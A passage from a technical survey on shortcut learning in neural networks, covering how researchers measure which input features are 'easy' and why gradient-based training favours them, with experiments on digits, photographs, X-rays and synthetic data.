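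Murali and colleagues also use prediction depth to detect shortcuts, which raises the circularity problem again. They call a spurious feature harmful for a network if breaking its link with the label would make the task harder for that network. In one test, a network had to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The mean depth was 53 when every diseased patient had a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and 75 when none of them did. An unexpectedly low depth on a hard medical task is a useful warning sign. But the depth is low because the network used the drain. If it had ignored the drain, the depth would presumably have stayed high and the drain would have counted as harmless. So this comparison isn't independent evidence that networks use whatever is easiest.

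Boland, Goatman and colleagues developed the method for medical images in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (2024). According to *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), they trained one network on images without shortcuts and another on images with an artificial shortcut, such as a small red square that always appeared with one class. They then compared the two networks' mean depths on the same test images. Boland and colleagues report that a shortcut's visual complexity, the layer at which its features appear, and the network's reliance on it are correlated. The method needs a dataset known to be free of shortcuts to compare against, and they tested it only on shortcuts they had added.

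The layer at which a shortcut shows up also depends on what kind of pattern it is. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared two networks of the same design on chest X-rays, one of which had trained with an artificial shortcut that always matched the correct label. That network became overconfident in its earliest layers when the shortcut was noise spread over the whole image, but only in later layers when the shortcut was confined to one place, even though all the shortcuts were equally predictive. *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features* likewise found that different types of artificial shortcut affect the layers of a network differently. A shortcut that shows up only in late layers may therefore be small and local, and not necessarily hard to learn.

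### Colour, shape and the space of possible networks

A component can be a property of an object, such as its colour or shape, as well as a separate region of the image. The colour and shape of a single object can each indicate the label, and researchers can vary them independently. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) used this to build a test called WCST-ML in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* They named it after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a clinical test of how flexibly people change the rule they use to sort cards.

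In the training images, all the cues change together. Class 1 might contain only small red triangles, class 2 medium green squares and class 3 large blue ellipses. A network could classify these perfectly by size, colour or shape. The test images contain every combination, such as a small blue square, and the network's answer to such an image shows which cue it used. Scimeca and colleagues compute the network's accuracy separately for each cue, labelling all the combinations by that cue alone. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% under the colour labels and 33.3% under each of the others.

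Scimeca and colleagues tested a fully connected network, a convolutional ResNet-20 and a vision transformer on simple drawn objects with four cues (colour, scale, shape and orientation), using ten random starts for each network. All three relied mostly on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored close to 33.3% on the other three cues, while the ResNet-20 also used scale, shape and orientation, in decreasing order. Without colour as a cue, the networks relied mostly on scale.

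On photographs of faces, the networks relied on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age. None of the three cues fully explained the networks' perfect score on images like those they were trained on, so the networks probably also used some cue that nobody had labelled. This is a problem for any ranking of components, because researchers can only rank the ones they know about.

To explain these preferences, Scimeca and colleagues look at the space of all possible parameter settings. Many settings fit the training images perfectly. Some classify by colour and others by orientation. If the colour settings take up far more of the space, training is more likely to end at one of them. The space has too many dimensions to measure these shares directly, so Scimeca and colleagues estimated them in two ways.

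One experiment estimated how large a region of parameter space leads a network to use each cue. It started with a network that already classified by a given cue, having been trained on all combinations of cues with that one as the label. The researchers then shifted the network's parameters by a random amount and trained it again on images in which all the cues agreed. The further they could shift the parameters without the network losing the cue, the larger they took that cue's region to be. Networks that began with colour kept using it even after large shifts, while networks that began with another cue gradually switched to colour as the shifts grew. Colour had the largest region, followed by shape, scale and orientation.

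The other was to connect a colour network to an orientation network by a path of parameter settings that all fit the training images. The networks along this path classified by colour until near the end, where they switched to orientation.

Neither estimate really avoids the circularity objection. The retraining uses the images on which all the cues agree, so it still measures which cue the network comes to rely on when it trains on all of them together, only from a different starting point. It does show that the preference for colour isn't due to the usual starting point.

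Scimeca and colleagues also measured the difficulty of each cue without joint training. They trained ResNet-20s of different widths to classify by a single cue and recorded how many parameters the network needed to get its training error below 1%. Colour needed 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, since even the largest network they tried could not fit it. This order matches the one in which the ResNet-20 used the cues.

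The parameter count is a rough stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, which no procedure can compute exactly. Scimeca and colleagues use it to link the two parts of their argument. Earlier work had proposed that if someone sets a network's parameters at random, the probability of getting a particular function $f$ is at most roughly

$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f) + b}$$

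where $K(f)$ is the complexity of the function and $a > 0$ and $b$ are constants. Complex functions would then be exponentially rare. Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam’s razor*, proved a related result for an idealised layered machine: adding layers pushes its outputs towards simple functions, until it eventually gives the same answer to everything. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* uses a count much like the number of parameters, and treats a function as simple if a few hidden units can express it.

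### Description length

None of these measures shows how to weigh simplicity against predictivity, which is necessary for the noisy slab data. Marty and colleagues propose a way to measure both in bits.

Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the training images, but only the sender has the labels. The sender could transmit every label in full. Alternatively, the sender could first transmit a model that predicts labels from images, and then only the corrections that the receiver needs. A label to which the model $p$ gives the probability $p(y \mid x)$ costs $-\log_2 p(y \mid x)$ bits, which is the cross-entropy loss with base-2 logarithms. The total for $N$ images is

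$$L(p) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $L(p)$ is the cost of the model. This is called a two-part code. Marty and colleagues suggest that a trained network uses the feature whose model gives the smallest total.

The model cost is paid once, while the label cost grows with the number of images. Write $\ell$ for the average label cost per image. A complex feature then becomes the cheaper choice once

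$$N > \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{\ell_{\text{simple}} - \ell_{\text{complex}}}$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and gives the right label 75% of the time, while a shape rule takes 5,000 bits and is always right. Specifying each correct label then takes about 0.81 more bits with the colour rule and none with the shape rule. The shape rule takes fewer bits in total after 4,900 / 0.81, or about 6,000 images. With fewer images, the network should use colour.

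If two components are equally predictive, the denominator is zero and the switch never happens, no matter how large the dataset is. This agrees with the results on digits and photographs, where the digit is simpler and at least as predictive.

The formula may also explain the noisy slab data. The linear coordinate leaves one bit of uncertainty about the label on the ambiguous 10% of examples, or 0.1 bits per example on average. Learning the slabs therefore lowers the total number of bits only if it takes less than 0.1 bits per training example more than learning the linear coordinate. A dataset can easily be large enough for a network to learn the slabs when they are the only feature available, but too small for them to give the lower total. If that is what happened, the networks should switch to the slabs with enough extra data.

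To use the formula, Marty and colleagues need to know $L(p)$ for a real feature. They estimate it from how fast a network learns. They shuffle every other feature, so that only one carries information, and train networks on larger and larger sets of images. Each time, they measure the loss on images the network has not yet seen. The cost of the feature is the total excess loss along the way:

$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[-\log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i) + \log_2 p_N(y_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

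Here $p_i$ is the network trained on the images before the $i$th, and $p_N$ is the final one. A feature that takes few examples to learn has a low cost. This is the learning-speed measure in an exact form, and it uses no joint training. (In practice they retrain only at selected dataset sizes, since retraining after every image would take far too long.)

Their test used small images of handwritten digits, and the network had to decide whether each digit was at least five. In one set-up, the digit's shape always determined the label, and its colour, red or green, matched the label 75% of the time. They trained fully connected networks on datasets of many sizes and shuffled one feature at a time to see which one each network relied on. Networks trained on little data relied on colour, while those trained on more relied on shape.

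In another set-up, the complex feature was the spurious one. The label agreed with the digit only 85% of the time. Colour was uninformative by itself, but a watermark in the last column of pixels showed how to interpret it. To use the watermark, the network had to memorise 100 random patterns. The networks relied on the digit's shape, the intended feature, when they had an intermediate amount of training data, and switched to the watermark when they had more.

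Marty and colleagues then varied the noise in the features and the number of watermark patterns. For each version, they compared the dataset size at which the networks switched features with the size predicted from the code lengths. As they expected, the networks switched away from colour at smaller dataset sizes when the colours were noisier, and switched to the watermark at larger sizes when there were more watermark patterns. The predicted and actual sizes had a correlation of 0.976 and were also close in absolute terms.

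This is probably the best answer to the circularity objection so far, because the separate learning curves predicted when the networks would switch as well as which feature they would use. The evidence is still narrow, since the networks had two hidden layers and the images were artificial. The theory is also limited to models that use one type of feature at a time, so it predicts a sudden switch, whereas the real networks switched gradually and seemed to use some of both features near the transition.

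### Where the measures disagree

An MNIST digit is easier than a CIFAR-10 photograph by every one of these measures that has been applied to both. Their rankings are less consistent for components of intermediate difficulty. Murali and colleagues also scored several datasets by the average uncertainty of a group of linear classifiers, which gives another ranking to compare with those from prediction depth and Teney and colleagues' accuracies.

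| Component | Prediction depth | Uncertainty of linear classifiers | Accuracy alone (Teney and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.2 | 0.49 | 99.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.9 | 0.53 | 77.4% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 5.0 | 1.04 | – |
| SVHN | 5.9 | – | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.8 | 1.59 | 68.7% |

Clothing ranks as easier than house numbers by prediction depth but harder by accuracy. The choice of classes may well explain this. Teney and colleagues used pullovers and coats, which look alike in small grey images, and a network with only 16 units per layer. Ease therefore depends on the task and the network, so a ranking of whole datasets may not hold for the two classes in a stack.

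A measure based on very simple networks can also miss shortcuts that larger networks learn. Murali and colleagues trained a small convolutional model to recognise chest drains, and its AUC was only 0.58, barely better than guessing, so a chest drain is not an easy feature by that measure. Yet their much larger DenseNet-121 detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.94 when the diseased patients had drains and 0.74 when they did not.

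Scimeca and colleagues' measures conflict on whether scale or shape is easier. Shape occupies a larger region of parameter space, but scale needs fewer parameters. The ResNet-20 relied more on scale than on shape.

A pattern with a short description can also be hard to learn. A coordinate with a thousand evenly spaced slabs takes one line of code to describe, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. But separating the slabs takes 999 cuts, and Shah and colleagues note that gradient-based training fails on such patterns when the number of slabs is large. Marty and colleagues' estimate would be very high for this coordinate, because it measures how many examples a network needs rather than the length of the shortest program.

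Because these measures disagree, the argument can become circular again. A researcher who finds that a network relies on scale can cite the parameter count as evidence that scale is easier, and one who finds that a network relies on shape can cite the size of the regions as evidence that shape is. Either result would then seem to confirm that networks use the easiest component. The claim is testable only if the researcher names the measure, the classes and the type of network before looking at what the network used.

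## Why training settles on the easy component

The path that gradient descent takes must explain why networks ignore the photograph. The loss alone doesn't explain it, because a rule that uses both the digit and the photograph would classify the training stacks at least as well as one that uses only the digit. In a linear classifier with two perfectly predictive components, the path of gradient descent is simple enough to calculate.

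### Two components in a linear classifier

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the input be the pair of numbers $(ay, by)$. Either number gives away the label, and $a$ and $b$ set how strongly each component shows up in the input. The classifier has one weight for each, and its margin, the logit multiplied by the label, is $m = aw_1 + bw_2$. The answer is right when the margin is positive. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rates

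$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = a\,g, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = b\,g, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

Here $g$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class. It multiplies both rates, so weights that start at zero stay in the ratio $a$ to $b$. The logit multiplies each weight by its component, so the two contributions are in the ratio $a^2$ to $b^2$.

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, the weaker component supplies $0.09/1.09$, or about 8%, of the logit. Longer training increases both contributions but leaves this share unchanged.

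This classifier would follow the stronger component whenever the two conflict. The earlier $3s + c$ network is the case in which $a^2$ is three times $b^2$. So a difference in strength is enough to explain which component decides the answer. It doesn't explain why the photograph barely affected the logits of Shah and colleagues' networks, because 8% is small but not zero.

### A component that needs hidden units

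The photograph is also harder because no weighted sum of its pixels separates automobiles from trucks well. The network must first develop hidden units that respond to useful features, and those units start with small random weights.

To see what difference this makes, suppose the first component keeps its direct weight $w$, but the second has to pass through a hidden unit with an incoming weight $v$ and an outgoing weight $u$. The margin is now $m = aw + buv$, and the rates are

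$$\frac{dw}{dt} = a\,g, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = b\,g\,v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = b\,g\,u$$

Each of the hidden unit's two weights grows at a rate proportional to the other, and both start close to zero. If $w$ starts at zero and the hidden unit's weights start at a small value $\varepsilon$, the easy component contributes $a^2\tau$ to the margin and the harder one contributes $b\varepsilon^2 e^{2b\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the total of $g$ over training so far.

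With $a = 1$, $b = 0.3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the model can learn the harder component on its own, but it takes over four times as long to reach 90% confidence as it does with the easy component alone. When both components are present, the harder one supplies only about 0.01% of the logit by the time the loss falls to 0.01, the level at which Shah and colleagues stopped training.

After that, $g$ is below 0.01 and still shrinking, so $\tau$ hardly grows. The harder component would in theory catch up, because an exponential eventually overtakes a straight line, but in this example that would take more than $10^{16}$ times as long as it took to reach a loss of 0.01. The model can still learn the harder component, but the gradient becomes too small for it to make much progress.

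### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for a related case, in which one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some of them. A network learns the frequent feature faster, which lowers its loss on all the examples, including the only ones from which it could have learned the rarer feature.

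*Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the idea to features that differ in strength, using two classes of points arranged as interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden ReLU units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The points were then shifted slightly, so that a straight line could just fit between the classes, and a network trained on the shifted points used only the horizontal coordinate. Its boundary ran very close to the points, even though a curve could have kept well away from them. Longer training, several standard forms of regularisation, a different optimiser and a different architecture did not make the network learn a curved boundary again.

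The formal result concerns very wide networks, which behave almost like linear functions of their parameters throughout training. The analysis splits what such a network can learn into features, each with a strength $s_j$, and writes $z_j^*$ for the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

The theorem shows that making feature 1 stronger weakens the network's response to feature 2 when feature 1 is the stronger of the two and both occur in the same training examples. It assumes two classes, cross-entropy loss and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). If no training example contained both features, the network would learn them independently.

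The linear classifier above behaves the same way with weight decay of strength $\lambda$. Its weaker component ends up contributing $b^2 g/\lambda$ to the margin. A larger $a$ raises the total margin, which lowers $g$, so the weaker component contributes less even though $b$ is unchanged.

This result gives only the direction of the effect, so it proves that features compete but not that a network will ignore one of them. It also assumes that the features are fixed from the start, which leaves out the slow development of hidden units. Still, *Gradient Starvation* offers some evidence that the form of the loss matters. In the theory, replacing weight decay with a penalty on large logits removes the competition. The same change also restored the curved boundary between the crescents.

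### Margins and memorised exceptions

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ask why a network would rely on a shortcut that is sometimes wrong when the intended feature is always right.

Their answer starts with cross-entropy, which never quite reaches zero. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, it can always lower the loss by scaling up its weights. Over time, the direction of the weights approaches that of the max-margin solution, the smallest set of weights (measured by the sum of their squares) that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Training therefore favours features that provide a large margin for a small weight.

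In their example, each input has $d$ numbers. The first is a shortcut, $+B$ or $-B$, whose sign agrees with the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. The second is the label itself, and the rest are random noise. With $B = 10$, $d = 300$ and 1,000 training examples, a linear classifier had 100% training accuracy but less than 40% test accuracy. Its test accuracy was still below chance after 50,000 epochs, when its training loss was around $10^{-9}$, so the poor test accuracy was not caused by a failure to fit the training data.

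To get a margin of 1 from the intended feature, the classifier needs a weight of 1, which adds 1 to the sum of squares. The shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1, which adds 0.01. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on some number $k$ of exceptions, but the classifier can correct these by memorising their noise. By a rough count, this adds $4k/d$ to the sum of squares, because each exception needs its margin raised from $-1$ to $1$ and its noise has a squared length of about $d$. When exceptions are few compared with the number of inputs, the shortcut and the memorised noise together cost less than the intended feature. (With about 100 exceptions and 300 inputs, as in the experiment, memorising one example disturbs the others too much for this count to be accurate.)

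Puli and colleagues prove a version of this argument. If fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions, and $B$ and $d$ are large enough, the max-margin classifier very probably gets more of its output from the shortcut than from the intended feature. This can happen even with fewer parameters than training examples. They also prove that when there are fewer inputs than examples, a classifier with exactly the same margin on every training example must use only the intended feature. Loss functions that push the margins towards a common value reduced shortcut learning in their tests on several image and language tasks.

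The argument fits the noisy slab data well, since networks there also relied on the less predictive coordinate and apparently memorised the exceptions. It explains less about stacks in which both halves always predict the label correctly. The max-margin solution for the two-component classifier has weights in the ratio $a$ to $b$, which gives the same 8% share as before.

Puli and colleagues blame shortcuts on the pursuit of large margins, while Shah and colleagues blame the failure to reach them, noting that their networks used only one coordinate and ended up with a needlessly small margin. Both can be right, because the max-margin result for linear classifiers concerns features that are available from the start. A network with hidden units has to build its harder features, and the gradient may become too small before it has done so.

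### Theorems for networks with hidden units

Shah and colleagues prove that this kind of neglect occurs in a network with one hidden layer of $h$ ReLU units. In their data, one coordinate is $-1$ or $1$ according to the class. A second, a slab coordinate with three bands, is 0 for one class and either $-1$ or $1$ for the other. The remaining $d - 2$ coordinates are noise. After training, the weights on the two informative coordinates have the sizes

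$$|w_{\text{linear}}| \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{h}}, \qquad |w_{\text{slab}}| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dh}\,\log d}\right)$$

The weight on the linear coordinate is at least about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the weight on the slab coordinate, which has barely moved from its random starting value. Yet the network classifies new examples almost without error.

The slab coordinate averages to zero in both classes, so a unit that responds to it roughly linearly gets almost no useful gradient from it at first. The linear coordinate provides a useful gradient from the start. At its final weight, about half the hidden units respond to a given example and each contributes $2/h$ to the output, so the margin is about 1. The theorem uses the hinge loss, which is zero once the margin reaches 1, so the linear coordinate alone removes nearly all of the loss.

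The theorem covers a bounded number of training steps, with large batches and small initial weights. It also assumes that the output weights are fixed, so only the hidden layer learns. It therefore does not show what happens in deeper networks or after much longer training, and it is not directly about images.

A shrinking gradient can't be the only cause, however. *The Rich and the Simple* analyses a network trained on a loss whose slope stays constant. The negative examples form one cluster on the left, and the positive examples form two on the right, one above the other. The best boundary is bent and uses both coordinates, but when gradient descent takes very small steps, every hidden unit turns towards the horizontal axis and the boundary becomes a straight vertical line. This proof also fixes the output weights, and it assumes unlimited data. It suggests that the network can settle on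 the easy direction simply because that direction contributes more to every hidden unit's gradient, and that a flattening loss then makes it harder for the network to recover.

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* describes this pull for general data, with both layers learning and weights that start very close to zero. While the outputs are still tiny, every example has the same influence on training and the hidden units don't affect one another. What matters for a unit with incoming weights $v$ is

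$$G(v) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\phi(v, x_i)$$

where $\phi$ is the unit's response, a slightly smoothed ReLU, and $n$ is the number of examples. $G$ measures how well that response agrees with the labels. Units that turn towards the directions where $G$ is largest in size grow fastest. Once they have grown, the others are negligible by comparison.

The number of these directions depends on the data, not the number of hidden units, so a wider network mostly gets more copies of the same few features. That would help explain why even very wide networks ignored the slabs. The paper also shows that the bias strengthens late in training for a particular non-linear pattern, but this result relies on an assumption about a four-unit network that the authors checked only by experiment.

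LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) give the most complete proof so far in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They analyze how a two-layer ReLU network trains from random initialization and how accurate it is on new data. Both layers are trained by SGD on the logistic loss. Each input is a list of $d$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is positive if the first two values differ and negative if they match, a pattern called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither value alone carries any information about the label. The third value is a shortcut that matches the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples.

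Early in training, the network's weights on the shortcut and on the XOR pattern can both grow exponentially. Each step also adds a fixed amount to them, which is about $\sqrt{d}$ times larger for the shortcut, ignoring logarithms, so the shortcut gets a head start. As the network becomes confident, the growth of the XOR weights slows by a factor of $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, where $\bar\gamma$ is the average margin that the shortcut provides. The factor $g$ in the hidden-unit model above shrinks in the same way.

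LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, for large $d$, the network ends up with nearly 100% accuracy on examples where the shortcut is right and nearly 0% where it is wrong. This happens with about as much data as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR when there is no shortcut, which rules out a lack of examples as the reason the network didn't learn the harder pattern.

The proof requires the exceptions to become rarer as $d$ grows, faster than $1/\log d$. With a fixed fraction of exceptions, the shortcut stops growing once the network's confidence in it matches how often it is right. From then on, the exceptions keep supplying gradient. In a simplified model with one hidden unit, the XOR weights then grow at the rate

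$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

which is about 0.40 with 10% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%, and approaches zero as the exceptions disappear. Simulations with 100 inputs also showed the network learning XOR when exceptions were common enough. *Complexity Matters* (2024) had already found in experiments that simpler or more reliable spurious features slow the learning of the core feature, and that networks keep the spurious feature even after they have fully learned the core one.

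### Changing the optimiser

All these theorems assume simplified data. A more direct test is to change how fast a real network learns each component, without changing the images, and see whether its reliance on each one changes too.

One way to do this is to change the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. If the two-component linear classifier were trained using only the sign of each gradient, so that both weights moved by the same amount, the contributions would be in the ratio $a$ to $b$ instead of $a^2$ to $b^2$. The weaker component's share would rise from 8% to 23%. The popular optimiser Adam behaves like this when it keeps no memory of past gradients. *The Rich and the Simple* proves that, on the three clusters described above, this sign-based rule learns a bent boundary that uses both coordinates.

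Muon, the optimiser that Yunis tried on the stacked images, equalises the updates differently. It treats the weights between two layers as a matrix, splits the gradient into independent directions, and gives every direction the same step size. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, worked out the effect for a linear model with squared-error loss. If $W_c^*$ is the final weight on component $c$ and $s_c$ is the strength of that component in the inputs, the weight after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ is approximately

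$$W_c^*\left(1 - e^{-\eta s_c t}\right) \text{ with gradient descent}, \qquad \min(\eta t,\; W_c^*) \text{ with simplified Muon}$$

Gradient descent learns strong components sooner than weak ones, while Muon learns all components at the same speed until each is fully learned. Both reach the same solution in this model, so the choice of optimiser affects the result only if training stops early.

Vasudeva and colleagues then trained a network on images of coloured digits. The colour matched the digit's class in 99% of them. The strongest directions in these images corresponded to colour, and the digit's shape appeared only in weaker ones. Muon did better than two comparable optimisers on test images with the opposite colours, particularly early in training.

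If Muon helps because it puts more emphasis on weak components, it should do harm when the weak component is the shortcut. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found that it does. They added a single bright pixel to each MNIST digit, in a position set by the digit's class, and trained a small convolutional network. Some test images had no added pixel, and others had the pixel for the wrong class, to show whether the network relied on the pixel or the digit.

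With the pixel at its standard brightness, the network trained with SGD relied more on the digit, and the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. The researchers then varied the brightness and recorded each network's best accuracy on plain digits during training. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright. Adam could also do worse than SGD, so the advantage it showed on six datasets with spurious features in *The Rich and the Simple* does not always hold.

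This is good evidence that learning speed affects which component a network uses, because the same change of optimiser had opposite effects depending on which component was stronger. It also suggests that the easiest component to learn need not be the one with the simplest rule. A rule that checks one pixel is about as simple as a rule can be, yet in this experiment networks trained with SGD relied more on the stronger component, the digit, presumably because a digit covers many pixels and produces a larger gradient.

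Muon may have failed on Yunis's stacked images because it can only equalise directions already present in the gradient. This helps the network learn a component that is weak but available, such as a faint pixel, but may not help it learn one that needs hidden units it has not yet developed.

### Making the easy cue unreliable at first

The other intervention removes the easy component's early advantage without changing the optimiser. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) generated images of four shapes filled with four textures, with shape as the label. During ordinary training, texture was a highly reliable clue to the label. In another condition, the networks trained first on images with random textures. Park and colleagues then measured conflict accuracy, or how often a network gives the correct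 shape when the texture belongs to a different class.

| Training of the small convolutional network | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Conflict accuracy | Answers that follow the texture, on conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture reliable from the start | 0.894 | 0.056 | 0.879 |
| Random textures first | 0.877 | 0.812 | 0.102 |

The two networks perform almost the same on ordinary test images, but one classifies by texture and the other by shape, as gradient starvation predicts. A network that has already learned shape has a low loss when the texture becomes reliable, so only a small gradient remains for learning the texture.

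Park and colleagues also tried degraded images in which the texture still predicted the label. These protected the networks much less than images in which the texture was unreliable. In a similar experiment with textured digits, they varied how often the texture matched the label in the first stage of training, then trained the network for one epoch on images with a strong shortcut. Conflict accuracy was 0.633 when the texture had matched the label 25% of the time in the first stage, 0.125 when it had matched 75% of the time, and 0.032 when it had always matched.

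These comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of timing. A network that starts with random textures also sees more images in which texture is useless, so texture is a less reliable clue over the whole of training. To separate timing from reliability, one would need to show the same random-texture images at the end of training, or spread throughout it.

The benefit was also short-lived on CIFAR-10 photographs with textures laid over them. Two convolutional networks that began with uninformative textures had an average conflict accuracy of 0.305, compared with 0.088 when the texture matched the label 75% of the time. One epoch of training with a strong texture shortcut reduced their accuracy from 0.305 to 0.047. After 48 epochs it was 0.000, and the networks followed the texture on every conflict image.

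This doesn't necessarily contradict gradient starvation. At 0.305, the networks had learned the objects only weakly, so their loss was probably still high enough to provide plenty of gradient for learning the texture. An early start seems to protect the harder component only if the network learns it thoroughly before the easy one becomes reliable.

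## When networks also use the harder component

If the gradient for the harder component shrinks toward zero because the easy one has already removed the loss, a network should learn more of the harder component when the easy one removes only part of the loss. This happened in Kirichenko and colleagues' partly mismatched stacks, but not on the noisy slab data. Other experiments limit the easy component in different ways, and in most of them the network uses both components.

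### When the easy component is often wrong

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) tested an easy feature against a hard one that was usually more reliable. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 carried the easy feature, which a single weighted sum can extract, and the other 16 carried the hard one, an XOR feature that no weighted sum can extract. The hard feature gave the right label 90% of the time, and the rate for the easy feature ranged from 50% (chance) to 100%.

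They trained a five-layer fully connected network on 256 of these lists. To measure how much it relied on one feature, they tested it on lists where the other feature no longer predicted the label.

When the easy feature was not very predictive, the network relied on the hard one. As the easy feature became more predictive, the network shifted towards it too early. It already relied more on the easy feature when that feature was right 80% of the time and the hard feature was right 90% of the time.

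The best possible classifier would not have done this. Hermann and Lampinen sampled the two features independently for each label, so the best classifier adds up the evidence from both, and a feature that is right with probability $p$ contributes

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

in favour of the label it points to. That is 2.20 for the hard feature and 1.39 for an easy feature with a predictivity of 80%. Whenever the two disagree, the best answer is the one that the hard feature points to, and this remains true until the easy feature's predictivity passes 90%.

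Hermann and Lampinen also followed the network during training in a case where the easy feature was right only 65% of the time. They used decoders, which are separate classifiers trained to read a feature from a network's internal activity. Before any training, a decoder could read the easy feature from the last hidden layer with about 75% accuracy, but the hard feature only at chance. The network then learned the easy feature first. As it learned the hard one, it used the easy one less, though it never dropped it completely, and its accuracy on the hard feature stayed below 80%. (Part of that shortfall may simply be due to having only 256 examples of an XOR pattern.)

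After training, decoders could read the easy feature fairly well even if it had never predicted the label. They could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. A stronger decoder, with a hidden layer and 2,048 training examples, did little better. Yet decoders could read single input values from either half of the list with around 80% accuracy. So the values needed to compute the XOR feature were still there, but the network had not combined them.

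The same paper also uses images of objects that each have a shape, a texture and a colour. In untrained networks, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Hermann and Lampinen trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on images in which two of these properties each determined the label. The order was the same after training. In some layers, the harder of the two properties had become less decodable than in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

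This helps answer the circularity objection, because an untrained network cannot have learned to rely on anything. But the image experiments measured only what decoders could extract after training, not which property determined the network's answer.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) directly compared networks with the best possible classifier. They separated a feature's predictivity from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it. They controlled availability mainly by making one feature larger in the input than the other. They then measured shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the more available feature minus the best classifier's reliance on it. The subtraction matters because a good classifier should also make some use of a feature that is right 85% of the time.

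When each feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, networks relied too much on the more available one. If it was available enough, they relied on it more than the other feature even when it was less predictive. The bias grew with network depth. The image version used a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape, even when it was less predictive.

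Linear models showed relatively little bias. When both features are sometimes wrong, there is one best combination of weights, and a linear model will reach it if it trains for long enough, whatever the size of each feature. In the earlier two-component linear classifier, both components predicted the label perfectly, so many combinations of weights could bring the loss towards zero. Training always led to one in which the stronger component supplied most of the logit.

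The type of network also affects whether it learns a hard but reliable feature. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, used parity features, which depend on whether a hidden half of the bits in a string contains an odd number of ones. The network has to learn which bits are in that half. There are 6 possible halves in a 4-bit string and 252 in a 10-bit string, so longer strings make the feature harder to learn. Transformers handled noisy labels better than fully connected networks, but had trouble with complex features, even highly predictive ones.

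According to Marty and colleagues, more data should favour the complex feature, and Paren's fully connected networks did improve steadily with more data. But a transformer did worse at learning a single parity feature when it was twice as wide and trained for twice as many steps on 30 times as many examples. Its accuracy on the training examples was also low, so the cause was slow learning rather than overfitting. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the fully connected networks and used a different learning rate, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the architecture.

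### When the easy component only narrows the choice

An easy component can also be perfectly reliable but incomplete. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, paired each digit with two classes of photograph. In training, a one always came with an automobile or a cat, and a two with a dog or a truck. The label was the class of the photograph, which gave four classes with 5,000 images each. (Du added the digit as a fourth channel alongside red, green and blue, so it covered the same area as the photograph instead of sitting above it.)

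The photograph alone determines the label here, so a network could classify the images without using the digit. Du trained a ResNet-18 and tested it on all eight combinations of digit and photograph to see whether it used the digit. The table shows the label it usually predicted for each combination.

| Photograph | With a one | With a two |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile | automobile | truck |
| Truck | automobile | truck |
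| Cat | cat | dog |
| Dog | cat | dog |

The network used the digit to narrow the choice to two classes and the photograph to choose between them. It gave images with a one either of the two labels paired with that digit in training 99.73% of the time. When the photograph in these images showed a dog, the network classified it as a cat 99.00% of the time.

Du summarizes this behaviour with two scores. One is ordinary accuracy averaged over the four classes, which was 49.35%. In half of the test images, the digit comes from the wrong pair, so a network that always follows the digit mislabels them and can't exceed 50% accuracy. This network came close to that limit.

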